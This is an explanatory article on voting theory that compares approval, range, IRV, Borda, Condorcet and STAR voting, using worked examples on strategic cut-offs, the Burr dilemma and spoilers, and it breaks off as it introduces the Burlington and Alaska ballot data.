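# Approval voting compared with range voting and other single-winner systems: spoilers, regret and simplicity

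## The voting systems and how each picks a winner

A single-winner voting system fills one post, such as mayor or president. It combines a ballot, which sets what a voter can express, with a count, which turns the ballots into a winner. When only two candidates stand, almost everyone accepts that the one with more supporters should win. With three or more, that agreement ends, and different systems can pick different winners from the same voters with the same opinions. *Approval Voting* (Weber, 1995) recounts that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda pointed out one cause of trouble in 1770. Several similar candidates may split the votes of a majority, so that a candidate the majority opposes comes first.

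Approval voting and range voting are two modern answers to Borda's complaint. Approval voting lets a voter support as many candidates as they like, while range voting lets them give each candidate a number. Supporters compare the two systems with each other, with the ordinary ballot on which voters mark one candidate, and with the ranked ballots now used in parts of the United States.

### The rules

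Plurality voting is the system most people know. Each voter marks one candidate, and the candidate with the most marks wins, even without a majority.

Approval voting uses the same ballot as plurality voting, but voters can mark every candidate they approve of instead of only one. The candidate with the most marks wins.

In range voting, also called score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, say 0 to 10, and the highest total wins. Versions differ in their scales and in how they treat blanks. *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* uses a scale of 0 to 99, lets voters leave candidates blank, and elects the candidate with the highest average from the voters who scored them. If nobody leaves a blank, the total and the average pick the same winner.

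In instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest first places is eliminated, each of those ballots passes to the next remaining candidate on it, and the count repeats until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, trace IRV to a scheme for electing several people at once that the English lawyer Thomas Hare described in the 1850s. With three candidates, IRV picks the same winner as a separate second round between the top two, the system France uses to elect its president, provided that voters keep to their rankings.

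Borda's own remedy also has voters rank the candidates, then converts each place into points. With k candidates, a first place earns k − 1 points and each lower place earns one point less, so with three candidates the places earn 2, 1 and 0 points. The candidate with the highest total wins.

His contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet instead treated the rankings as a set of two-way contests, each won by the candidate whom more voters rank above the other. A candidate who beats every rival is the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet method is any system that always elects such a candidate if one exists. Sometimes there is none. If one voter ranks A, B, C, a second ranks B, C, A and a third ranks C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet methods need a further rule for elections with no Condorcet winner, and their results can differ only in those elections.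 The economist Duncan Black suggested falling back on Borda's points. The Schulze method, which *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) sets out formally, compares chains of victories instead. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, and the winner is the candidate whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

STAR (Score Then Automatic Runoff) voting is the youngest of the seven systems. Voters score the candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. In the runoff, each ballot counts as one vote for the finalist the voter scored higher, or for neither if the scores are equal. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, date its invention to 2014. Sara Wolk runs the Equal Vote Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for STAR. According to the coalition,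 the first public municipal office to go to the winner of a STAR vote was a council seat in Astoria, Oregon, on 1 December 2025.

### Approval voting as range voting with two scores

Write s(i, k) for the number that voter i gives to candidate k. Under range voting the total for candidate k is

S(k) = s(1, k) + s(2, k) + … + s(n, k),

where n is the number of voters, and the candidate with the largest S(k) wins. Now allow only two values for s, 0 and 1. The total S(k) becomes the number of voters who gave candidate k a 1, which is the number who marked that candidate, and the rule is approval voting.

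Multiplying every score by ten does not change the order of the candidates, so a voter who gives only 0s and 10s on a 0 to 10 range ballot is casting an approval ballot with as much weight as the scale allows.

Smith's *Range voting* (2000), the paper behind the modern campaign for that system, extends the idea to a family of systems. In each one, a ballot is a list of numbers, one per candidate, and the count adds up each candidate's numbers. The systems differ in which lists they allow. With three candidates, plurality allows 1, 0, 0 and Borda's system allows 2, 1, 0, each in any order. Approval allows any mixture of two values, and range voting allows any numbers within the limits. IRV, Condorcet methods and STAR are outside the family because one total per candidate is not enough to find their winners.

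The systems also differ in how many choices they give a voter. *Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) counts the choices that differ in effect. With m candidates, an approval ballot can be filled in 2^m ways, but approving everyone has the same effect as approving no one, which leaves 2^m − 1 choices. With three candidates, a voter has seven choices under approval voting and four under plurality (voting for one of the three or abstaining). A three-candidate range ballot on the 0 to 10 scale can be filled in 1,331 ways.

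### Where approval and range voting come from

Several people came up with approval voting independently. Guy Ottewell wrote an essay on it in 1968 that was not printed until 1977, according to Universal Workshop, which now publishes it in the pamphlet *Approval Voting*. Robert Weber proposed the system in response to two elections in which he had backed losing candidates while a graduate student at Cornell. In New York's 1970 US Senate race, the Conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 37% and 24%. A year later, a candidate won the five-way mayor's race in Ithaca, New York, with 29.1%.

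The political scientist Steven Brams started with "negative voting", in which a voter may vote either for one candidate or against one. Brams and Weber met at a Cornell workshop in the summer of 1976 and saw that negative voting and approval voting are equivalent with three candidates, since a vote against one has the same effect as a vote for each of the other two. With four candidates, approval voting also lets voters support two of the four, which negative voting doesn't allow. Brams then worked with the mathematician Peter Fishburn, and their 1978 article in the *American Political Science Review* was the first extended formal treatment of approval voting in political science. In *Going from Theory to Practice*, Brams and Fishburn (2003) write that Weber apparently coined the name. They also describe the "campaign" Brams began in 1979 to bring approval voting to New Hampshire's presidential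 primaries, but the bill never left committee.

Range voting has also developed through both mathematics and campaigning. Juries at the 1900 Olympics in Paris were already scoring gymnasts in whole numbers from 0 to 20. As an electoral system, though, range voting owes most to the mathematician Warren D. Smith, whose December 2000 paper compared it with 30 others in simulated elections and ranked it first. Smith and the engineer Jan Kok founded the Center for Range Voting in August 2005, according to *About CRV's co-founders*, and the centre's website has been the main source of argument for the system since. Supporters of both approval and range voting trace their system to medieval Venice. Brams and Fishburn count Venetian elections as approval voting, while the range voting campaign's timeline, *Who invented score voting?*, counts them as scoring on a three-point scale.

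The people who worked out the properties of these systems were often also trying to get them adopted. Readers can check a theorem or a count no matter who produced it, but advocates' hopes can more easily influence the choice of which elections to simulate and how voters behave in them.

### One electorate, seven counts

Suppose 100 voters must choose among three candidates, Left, Centre and Right. Each voter has a utility for each candidate, a number from 0 to 10 that measures how good that candidate's victory would be for that voter.

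| Number of voters | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 17 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Smith calls an outcome best for society if it has the largest sum of utilities over all voters. This sum assumes that a utility of 6 means the same for one person as for another, which philosophers and economists dispute. Smith also argues that if voters stated their utilities directly, one dishonest voter could claim an enormous utility and decide the election alone. A fixed scale limits how much any one voter can affect the result.

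An honest ballot reports the voter's opinions as the instructions ask. A strategic ballot is one that a voter chooses to improve the result, given how they expect others to vote. If all 100 voters cast honest ballots, the counts are as follows.

| System | Left | Centre | Right | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | Left |
| IRV, after Centre drops out | 48 | – | 52 | Right |
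| Borda, points | 88 | 125 | 87 | Centre |
| Condorcet, two-way contests won | 0 | 2 | 1 | Centre |
| Range, 0 to 10 | 432 | 700 | 418 | Centre |
| STAR, scoring round | 216 | 350 | 209 | – |
| STAR, runoff | 40 | 60 | – | Centre |
| Approval, one mark each | 40 | 25 | 35 | Left |
| Approval, 16 others also mark Centre | 40 | 41 | 35 | Centre |

IRV eliminates Centre, which has the fewest first places. Of its 25 ballots, 17 go to Right and 8 to Left, so Right overcomes Left's five-vote lead and wins by four. In two-way contests based on the same rankings, Centre beats Left by 60 to 40 and Right by 65 to 35, and Right beats Left by 52 to 48. Left, the plurality winner, therefore loses to both other candidates. For STAR, the voters halve their scores to fit the 0 to 5 scale, so 10, 6 and 4 become 5, 3 and 2.

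Approval voting needs two rows because voters' opinions alone do not determine their ballots. A Left supporter who rates Centre at 6 may honestly mark Left alone, or both Left and Centre, depending on their cut-off, the rating above which they approve a candidate. If the 25 Centre supporters mark only Centre, then Centre needs marks from 16 of the other 75 voters to win, and 15 produce a tie with Left. If the Centre supporters all mark their second choices too, Right rises to 52 and Left to 48, and Centre needs marks from 28 of the others to win. If none of the 75 mark Centre in that case, Right wins. Any of the three candidates can therefore win an honest approval election among these 100 voters. Mukherjee has the same problem when deriving every kind of ballot from one set of distances between voters and candidates. Plurality votes and rankings follow directly from the distances, but approval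 ballots need a threshold that the programmer has to choose.

The numbers in this example were chosen to make the systems disagree. Centre is the first choice of only a quarter of the voters but acceptable to nearly all of them, so it does better under systems that count broader support than under those that count only first choices. With other electorates, the systems disagree in other ways. Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters and four candidates in which the Borda and Condorcet winners differ. One voter ranks A, C, B, D, one ranks A, C, D, B, four rank C, A, B, D, and five rank B, D, A, C. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 6 to 5, C by 7 to 4 and D by 6 to 5. B has the most Borda points, 20 to A's 19. Under IRV, D and then A are eliminated, and C beats B by 6 to 5.

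Range voting can fail to elect a Condorcet winner as well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, five voters grade A, B and C from 0 to 4. Listed in the same voter order, A's grades are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, B's are 3, 3, 0, 3 and 0, and C's are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2. A wins with 13 points to C's 12 and B's 9, but C is the Condorcet winner because three of the five voters grade C above A and three grade C above B. With the same grades, STAR voting would send A and C to a runoff, which C would win 3 to 2.

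Alaska's August 2022 special election for its US House seat came close to the 100-voter pattern. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, analyzed the published ballot records. The Democrat Mary Peltola had 75,799 first places, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich had 58,973 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated, 11,290 of his ballots ranked nobody else, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But voters ranked Begich over Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 and over Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451, so Begich was the Condorcet winner. Unlike Left in the example, Peltola led on first places and also won the IRV count.

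Flanigan and Volić report that researchers working from a database of about 3,000 real elections with ranked ballots have found that IRV and Condorcet methods choose the same winner more than 99% of the time.

### Four notions for comparing them

Most arguments over these systems involve four ideas. The best known is the spoiler, a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. The second is regret, a term from the simulation studies for the difference in total utility between the best candidate and the winner. When Left beats Centre in the 100-voter election, the regret is 700 − 432 = 268, and Bayesian regret is the average over many simulated elections. Campaigners also argue about little-known candidates, and whether a voter not knowing a candidate should count against that candidate as much as disliking them. The fourth idea is a trade-off between ballots, since a range ballot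 can record far more of a voter's opinion, but an approval ballot is easier to explain, fill in and count.

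## How voters fill in approval and range ballots

Any of the three candidates could win an honest approval election among the 100 voters above, depending on where each voter sets the cut-off. Voting theorists have worked out where a voter who cares only about who wins should set it, and the same calculation shows which scores that voter should give on a range ballot.

### The gain from one candidate's score

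A ballot can change the result only when two candidates are tied or almost tied for first place. Suppose candidate j is just ahead of candidate k. A voter who gives k a higher score than j closes the gap by s(k) − s(j), and the chance that this makes k the winner grows in proportion to that difference. If k does win, the voter gains u(k) − u(j), the difference between their utilities for the two candidates. Write p(j, k) for the chance that a close race, if there is one, is between j and k. The expected gain from the ballot is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs of candidates, of

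p(j, k) × [s(k) − s(j)] × [u(k) − u(j)].

Grouping the terms by candidate leaves each score multiplied by a single number:

G(k) = the sum, over all rivals j, of p(j, k) × [u(k) − u(j)].

The total gain is s(1) × G(1) + s(2) × G(2) + … + s(m) × G(m) for m candidates. Each extra point for candidate k changes the gain by G(k), so the voter should give k the top score if G(k) is positive and the bottom score if it is negative. A middle score is as good only when G(k) is zero. The best range ballot therefore needs only top and bottom scores, which makes it an approval ballot. Smith derives this result for range voting, and Weber's *Approval Voting* uses the same sum to find the best approval ballot.

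In Weber's example, a voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, and thinks that a close race would be between A and B with probability 0.7, between A and C with probability 0.2, and between B and C with probability 0.1. Then G(A) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.5, G(B) = 0.7 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −3, and G(C) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.5. On a 0 to 10 range ballot, the voter should give A 10 and the others 0, for a gain of 55. An honest ballot of 10, 5 and 0 gains 55 − 15 = 40, about a quarter less.

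The terms of G are never negative for a voter's favourite and never positive for the candidate they like least. Marking the favourite therefore never hurts, and with three candidates the only question is whether to mark the middle one. Weber found that with four candidates, a voter should mark their first and third choices if the only possible close races are between their first and second choices and between their third and fourth. If candidates keep the same relative chances of being in contention whichever rival they face, the best ballot always marks every candidate above a single cut-off.

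### What the all-or-nothing result assumes

The argument for giving only top and bottom scores assumes that a voter's chance of changing the winner grows in proportion to the gap between the scores they give two candidates. This is reasonable among thousands of voters but can fail on a committee. Suppose a committee member prefers A to B and B to C, and gives A 10 and C 0. The other members' scores are equally likely to total 5 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, or 0 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. If the member gives B a 5 or 6, A wins in the first case and B in the second. Giving B a 10 elects B in both cases, and giving B a 0 elects A in the first case and C in the second, so a middle score is best.

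The general theorem in *Preference Intensity Representation*, which is also limited to large elections, covers voting systems that add up scores. Two such systems are strategically equivalent if they have the same extreme ballots, meaning ballots that are not mixtures of other ballots. Approval and range voting meet this condition. The equivalence does not hold in small elections, but even there, according to *Overstating*, extra grades do little to change which candidates can win.

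The result also assumes that voters care only about who wins. Smith calculates that if a million voters each lean 51 to 49 towards one of two candidates, the chance that one more ballot decides the election is about 10^−90. With odds that low, nobody who cares only about the winner should bother to vote, and Smith concedes that high turnout could be a reason not to take the analysis too seriously. People who vote for another reason, such as to express their opinion, may also fill in the ballot with that aim. Range voting campaigners argue in *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* that exaggerating the score of a candidate with no chance gains next to nothing, so voters might as well score that candidate honestly. In their 2004 exit poll in New York, only about a quarter of voters filled in a range ballot approval-style.

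Finally, voters need some idea of the tie chances to decide where to set the cutoff between top and bottom scores, although the all-or-nothing result holds whatever those chances are. The chances depend heavily on what voters believe about the race. The 10^−90 figure applies to a voter who knows that support splits 51 to 49. If the split could be anything from 0 to 100%, Smith's chance rises to roughly one divided by the number of voters.

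### Where to draw the line

A voter with no information about the race treats every tie as equally likely. G(k) is then proportional to u(k) minus the voter's average utility for all the candidates, so the voter should mark every candidate whose utility is above that average. Weber suggests that voters are often in this position when professional societies elect their officers.

Polls make some ties much likelier than others. Take a Left supporter among the 100 voters, with utilities of 10 for Left, 6 for Centre and 0 for Right. Whether to mark Centre depends on

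G(Centre) = 6 × p(Centre, Right) − 4 × p(Left, Centre).

The voter should mark Centre if a tie between Centre and Right is more than two-thirds as likely as a tie between Left and Centre. When Left and Centre lead the polls, a tie between them is by far the most likely, and marking Centre would cancel the voter's mark for Left.

When Left and Right lead, whether a Left supporter should also mark Centre depends on which of the two Centre is more likely to tie with. Smith assumes that a trailing candidate is equally likely to tie with any candidate ahead of them, which leads to a "moving average" rule. The voter gives the top score to the frontrunner they prefer and the bottom score to the other. They then go through the other candidates in poll order, giving the top score to each one they rate above the average of those already scored. The Left supporter rates Centre 6, which is above the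 average of 10 for Left and 0 for Right, so they mark Centre as well.

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, comes to a different rule. For Centre to tie with second-placed Right for first place, Left would have to fall behind both of them, so Centre's likeliest tie is with Left. In general, any trailing candidate's likeliest tie is with the leader. This gives what Laslier later called the leader rule:

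- Mark every candidate you prefer to the expected winner.
- Mark the expected winner if you prefer them to the expected runner-up.
- Mark nobody else.

Under this rule the Left supporter marks Centre when Right leads and Left is second, but not when Left leads and Right is second.

The ties rank this way because Laslier assumes that each mark has a small chance of going unrecorded, independently of every other mark. This assumption is nicknamed the "Florida tremble" after the disputed presidential count of 2000. In real elections, most of the doubt is about how other people will vote, and a poll that is wrong about one candidate is often wrong about a similar one too. Laslier notes that uncertainty about turnout would produce such correlated errors, which could rank the ties differently. The exact line is therefore less certain than the advice to separate the two frontrunners, which is the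 same under both rules. The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting, tells voters to start with the likely winners, mark the ones they prefer, and then mark any long shots they want to support.

If all 100 voters follow the same rule, the totals are as follows.

| What voters expect | Rule | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Above average | 40 | 100 | 35 |
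| Left and Right ahead | Moving average | 48 | 100 | 52 |
| Left first, Right second | Leader rule | 48 | 60 | 52 |
| Centre first, Right second | Leader rule | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| Centre first, Left second | Leader rule | 40 | 60 | 35 |

Centre wins every time, but not always for the same reason. If the Left and Right supporters had rated Centre at 4 instead of 6, Centre would be below their average. With no information, they would then mark only their favourites, and Left would win with 40 marks to Right's 35 and Centre's 25. The totals under the leader rule would stay the same, because that rule uses only the order of a voter's preferences. So when strategic voters have good polls, their approval ballots don't show how strongly they feel.

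### When polls and votes agree

The last three rows of the table also show what happens if voters keep reacting to polls. A poll of first choices puts Left ahead of Right, so the leader rule gives Centre 60, Right 52 and Left 48. Voters now expect Centre to beat Right, so the next round gives Centre 65, Left 40 and Right 35. They then expect Left to be the runner-up, and Centre gets 60. Further polls change nothing, because the voters' expectations now match the result.

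Laslier proves that any such resting point without ties elects the Condorcet winner. Each voter marks either the leader or the runner-up, never both, so their totals add up to the whole electorate. The leader therefore has more than half, and everyone else has less than half. Voters mark a candidate other than the leader exactly when they prefer that candidate to the leader, so a majority prefers the leader to each of the others. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest rival, there is exactly one such resting point. If there is no Condorcet winner, any expected winner will lose to someone whom a majority prefers.

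The theorem doesn't guarantee that voters will reach the resting point. According to *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*, a 2026 post by a supporter of the system, Rob LeGrand found the leader rule independently in 2002 and later supplied a case in which it cycles. Of 100 voters, 17 rank A, D, C, B; 17 rank A, B, D, C; 21 rank B, C, A, D; 18 rank C, B, A, D; 13 rank D, B, C, A; and 14 rank D, C, A, B. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 52 to 48, C by 51 to 49 and D by 56 to 44. If a poll puts D first and B second, the leader rule gives A 73 marks and B 56. With A in front, C gets 66 and B 52. With C in front, D gets 61 and B 51, so D is first and B second again. B comes second every time, with marks from more than half the voters. The post calls the example pathological and says most elections can be expected to settle within a few rounds.

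Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which each voter casts the best ballot given how likely they think each tie is, and the result justifies those expectations. Their example, as Weber describes it, is a version of Borda's complaint. A 60% majority is split evenly between two similar candidates, A1 and A2, and the other 40% support B. Half of the majority have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A1, A2 and B, the other half have 9, 10 and 0, and B's supporters have 0, 0 and 10.

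Suppose a majority of voters is split evenly between A1 and A2 but prefers both to B. Plurality voting then has three equilibria. In two of them, the majority unites behind A1 or A2, who beats B by 60 to 40. In the third, everyone votes for their favourite, and B wins with 40 while A1 and A2 get 30 each. No majority voter has a reason to switch, because A1 and A2 look equally able to catch B.

Approval voting also has three equilibria. In the first, the whole majority marks A1, B gets 40 marks, and A2 gets only the 30 from their own supporters. The second is the same with A1 and A2 swapped. In the third, a third of each majority camp marks both allies, so all three candidates get about 40. An A1 supporter who marks A2 loses 1 if that makes A2 beat A1 and gains 9 if it makes A2 beat B, so they are indifferent to marking A2 when a tie between A1 and A2 is nine times as likely as a tie between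 A2 and B. Borda's system has only three-way equilibria like this one.

Approval voting is the only one of the three systems that has equilibria in which A1 or A2 is the clear winner and none in which B is the clear winner. But B can still win the three-way race, and the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium voters will reach. Weber points out that candidates therefore have reason to persuade voters that they are the ones in contention.

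Smith describes laboratory elections in which the experimenters paid volunteers according to who won. The volunteers changed their votes in response to polls, as the theory predicts. They also learned to lie to the pollsters, which would undermine every rule that relies on polls. Smith discounts the lying because the experimenters polled every volunteer before every election, many times a day, while most real voters never speak to a pollster.

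### One set of preferences, many winners

Critics of approval voting dislike how much depends on where voters set the cut-off. The political scientist Richard Niemi, quoted by Laslier, complained in 1984 that the system "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". The mathematician Donald Saari, who favours Borda's system, objected more formally. *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting* (Saari and Van Newenhizen, 1985) considers 15 voters. Six rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. All of them mark their first choice, and some also mark their second. A always gets 6 marks, B gets between 5 and 9, and C gets between 4 and 15, so any of the three can win without any voter changing their ranking or voting dishonestly.

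They prove that with three or more candidates, every system that lets voters choose how their ranking counts has some sets of preferences from which every possible finishing order can result, even when there is a Condorcet winner. They add that this is most likely in close races between three or more candidates, the races that reformers use to discredit plurality voting. Borda's system gives only one result for each set of rankings, and here C wins with 34 points to B's 29 and A's 27.

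A 1988 article gives an example with 10,000 voters. All but one think A is excellent, B is mediocre and C is terrible, while the last voter prefers C to B and B to A. If everyone approves their top two candidates, B wins with 10,000 approvals to A's 9,999.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that indeterminacy is a virtue. Two voters who rank the candidates in the same order can set different cut-offs if one feels more strongly, so the result reflects how much voters care. The paper also cited data from a real election as evidence that strategic voters can easily manipulate Borda's system. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, showed that the winners under Borda's and other points systems, IRV and Condorcet methods are all possible approval winners for the same preferences.

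The cut-off rules help settle some of this. In the 15-voter example, a poll of first choices puts A ahead of B. Under the leader rule, B and C then tie on 9 marks each. The next round gives C 10, A 6 and B 5, whichever of B and C the voters treat as the new leader. C, the Condorcet winner, stays ahead from then on. In the 10,000-voter example, B wins only if the majority fear that C could win. If a poll shows A and B in front, the majority mark A alone, and A wins by 9,999 to 1. Saari's objection is therefore strongest where voters know little about each other's plans. But Brams and his colleagues also have their best case there, because the strength of a voter's feelings affects the above-average rule but not the leader rule.

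Range voting campaigners reply that a range ballot doesn't force voters to round B up to A's level. Suppose everyone who approved of B gives B 99 on the campaigners' 0 to 99 scale, except for 100 of the majority, who give 98. A then wins by 989,901 points to 989,900. This works only if some voters are willing to give a score that is poor strategy according to the all-or-nothing result.

### The Burr dilemma

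Approval voting has the most trouble with a divided majority, where two allied candidates are also each other's main rivals. Suppose 28 voters rank A1 first, A2 second and B last; 27 rank A2 first, A1 second and B last; and 45 want only B.

| How the 55 allied voters vote | A1 | A2 | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, all mark both allies | 55 | 55 | 45 | A1 and A2 tie |
| Approval, only the A2 camp marks both | 55 | 27 | 45 | A1 |
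| Approval, only the A1 camp marks both | 28 | 55 | 45 | A2 |
| Approval, all mark only their favourite | 28 | 27 | 45 | B |
| Range, 10 for the favourite and 9 for the ally | 523 | 522 | 450 | A1 |

A1's and A2's supporters each do best if the other camp approves both candidates while they approve only their own. If both camps approve only their own candidate, they elect B, whom they all like least. B wins outright if at most 16 of A2's supporters approve A1 and at most 17 of A1's supporters approve A2, so the majority can still defeat B if some of its voters approve only their favorite, but not if too many do.

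Candidates who seek support from the same voters face what the political scientist Jack Nagel named the Burr dilemma, after Aaron Burr, and likened to the game of Chicken. Nagel (2006), in *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting*, argues that the first four US presidential elections used a variant of approval voting, since each elector had two equal votes. In 1800 Burr and Thomas Jefferson, who were seeking support from the same electors, tied in the Electoral College, and Nagel blames the tie more on this tension than on miscalculation. He warns that if candidates urge supporters to mark only one name, their rivals will retaliate, and approval voting will slide back towards plurality voting.

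FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, gives a similar hypothetical example. Most voters prefer Smith to Jones, but Jones wins because everyone marks their top two candidates. Before the next election, Smith asks supporters to mark only one name. If only Smith's supporters do this, a third candidate, White, wins.

Nagel recommends more research on IRV, which works well in the example above. It eliminates A2 and transfers A2's 27 ballots to A1, who then beats B by 55 to 45. Smith and Smith, two range voting campaigners, accept that Nagel has found a real weakness in approval voting. They object that the 1800 election did not end in the disaster Nagel describes, since the two allies still finished ahead of everyone else. They name Portugal's 1986 presidential election as a more plausible case. They also argue that Nagel overlooks IRV's own strategic problems, which occur more often than the Burr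 dilemma in their collection of elections, though they admit that the collection is too small to prove the point.

Their solution is range voting. On a 0 to 99 scale, voters can give their favourite 99 and the ally 97, which records a preference and does the alliance little harm. With scores of 10 and 9 on a 0 to 10 scale, A1 wins by a point and B is far behind, as the last row of the table shows.

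That result would be hard to keep, because a single A2 supporter could reverse it by cutting A1's score from 9 to 7. For a voter with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, giving the ally a 0 is better when a tie between the allies is more than nine times as likely as a tie between the ally and B, as it is with totals of 523, 522 and 450. But A1's supporters can reason the same way. If every allied voter gives the ally a 7, the totals are 469, 466 and 450, and the majority still wins. If they all give a 6, the allies' totals fall to 442 and 438, and B wins with 450.

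Range voting therefore lets the allies be somewhat selfish without losing to B, but it doesn't change their incentive to be selfish. If every voter were fully strategic, range voting would have the same equilibria as approval voting. Its advantage depends on voters who prefer to score candidates honestly.

Approval voting can also do better than the dilemma suggests when allies disagree about facts. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) separates majorities whose members want different things from those whose members want the same thing but have different information about which candidate offers it. For the second kind, the model predicts that approval voting gives the result the voters would choose if they could pool their information and coordinate, while plurality and two-round elections do not. The prediction still holds if some members of the majority want different things, as long as there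 are not too many.

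## The spoiler effect under plurality and ranked voting

The spoiler effect includes Borda's split majority but is not limited to split votes. A losing candidate is a spoiler if the winner changes when you cross that candidate off every ballot, keep the others in the same order, and recount. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, also remove groups of losing candidates.

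Left wins under plurality with 40 of the 100 votes. If Right withdraws, Right's 35 supporters move to Centre, who beats Left by 60 to 40, so Right is a spoiler. Centre is also a spoiler, because Right beats Left by 52 to 48 if Centre withdraws. Under IRV, Right wins and Left is the spoiler, because Centre beats Right by 65 to 35 if Left withdraws. Removing Centre does not change the winner under IRV, which eliminates Centre first.

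Removing one loser from a three-candidate election leaves the winner in a two-way contest with the other loser, so the result changes only if that other loser would win the contest. *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect* (Miller 2023) therefore concludes that a three-candidate election under plurality or IRV has a spoiler exactly when the winner is not the Condorcet winner.

IRV therefore has a spoiler only in elections where plurality has one too. If the plurality winner is the Condorcet winner, they survive the first round of IRV because they have the most first-place votes, and then win the runoff. In a three-way IRV election, only the losing finalist can be a spoiler. The candidate with the fewest first-place votes cannot, though they often spoil plurality elections.

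### Split votes, clones and cycles

Vote-splitting happens when similar candidates divide voters who would otherwise unite behind one of them. It often produces a spoiler, but not always. In Florida in 2000, Pat Buchanan presumably took votes mainly from George W. Bush, but Bush still came first, so Buchanan was not a spoiler. A spoiler also doesn't have to resemble the candidate they hurt. Left spoils the IRV election for Centre, although most of Centre's own supporters prefer Right to Left.

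In 1987, the voting theorist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a narrower test called independence of clones. Candidates form a group of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A system passes if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a candidate outside the group wins.

Plurality fails this test. Suppose a second Left candidate joins the 100-voter race, every voter ranks the two Left candidates next to each other, and Left's 40 supporters split 21 to 19. Right then wins with 35 votes to Centre's 25, although Left won before the clone joined.

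IRV passes because it eliminates the Left candidate with 19 votes and transfers all 19 ballots to the other Left candidate, who is back to 40. The count then continues as before. The same thing happens in any IRV election. When a clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to another clone, so no outsider gains. An outsider eliminated while several clones remain has fewer first-place votes than any single clone, so they would also have trailed the one original candidate. The outsiders are therefore eliminated in the same order with or without the extra clones.

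Passing this test does not prevent Left from being a spoiler under IRV in the original example, because Left and Centre are not clones. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) points out that exact clones do not exist in real political elections.

However, no ranked system that settles two-candidate races by majority can always pass the removal test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in two-candidate races. Whoever wins the three-way race would lose to one of the others, so removing the third candidate changes the winner.

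In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) argue that some of these changes are reasonable. In their example, A beats C by one vote, B beats A by a larger margin, and C beats B by a still larger one. They would elect C, whose loss is the narrowest. Without B, A would win, so B is a spoiler by the removal test. But a majority prefers B to A, which is a good reason for B's presence to count against A.

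They therefore use a stricter definition. Candidate B is a spoiler for A if A would win without B, more voters prefer A to B than the reverse, and neither wins when B stands. A system that never allows this has "immunity to spoilers". Split Cycle, the Condorcet method they propose in the same paper, has this property. In the 100-voter plurality election, Right still counts as a spoiler for Centre, but Centre no longer counts as a spoiler for Right, because 65 voters prefer Centre to Right. Left still counts as a spoiler for Centre under IRV, since 60 voters prefer Centre to Left.

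### How IRV squeezes out the centre

With these 100 voters, IRV elects Right because it counts a ballot's second choice only after eliminating the first. The 75 Left and Right supporters all rank Centre second, but IRV eliminates Centre before counting any of those second choices. All 40 Left supporters prefer Centre to Right, but IRV never uses that preference because Left stays in until the final round.

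This is called the centre squeeze. A candidate between two strong rivals loses first-place votes to both, even if a majority would choose that candidate over either rival. If voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and prefer the nearest candidate, candidates at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 get 40%, 20% and 40% of the first-place votes. The middle candidate is eliminated first but would beat either of the others 60 to 40.

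Voters can sometimes prevent the squeeze by giving their first choice to someone other than their favourite, as plurality voters often do. If eight Left supporters rank Centre first, Centre leads Left by 33 to 32 in the first round. IRV then eliminates Left, and Centre beats Right by 65 to 35.

### Florida, Burlington and Alaska

In Florida in 2000, Bush won 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and the Green candidate Ralph Nader 97,488. Plurality ballots do not record second choices, so we cannot apply the removal test to them directly. But Gore would have finished ahead with a net gain of 538 votes from Nader's supporters, about one vote for every 181 of them. Holliday and Pacuit think it reasonable to assume that he would have gained enough. Among these three candidates, IRV would have eliminated Nader first and transferred his supporters' votes to their next choices.

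Burlington, Vermont, used IRV to elect its mayor in 2009. The last three candidates were the Progressive Bob Kiss, the Democrat Andy Montroll and the Republican Kurt Wright. Researchers can run the removal test on this election and on Alaska's special election of August 2022 because ballot records exist for both. The Burlington totals below come from Graham-Squire and McCune's table of ballots for the last three candidates. The Alaska totals come from their earlier paper, *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022).

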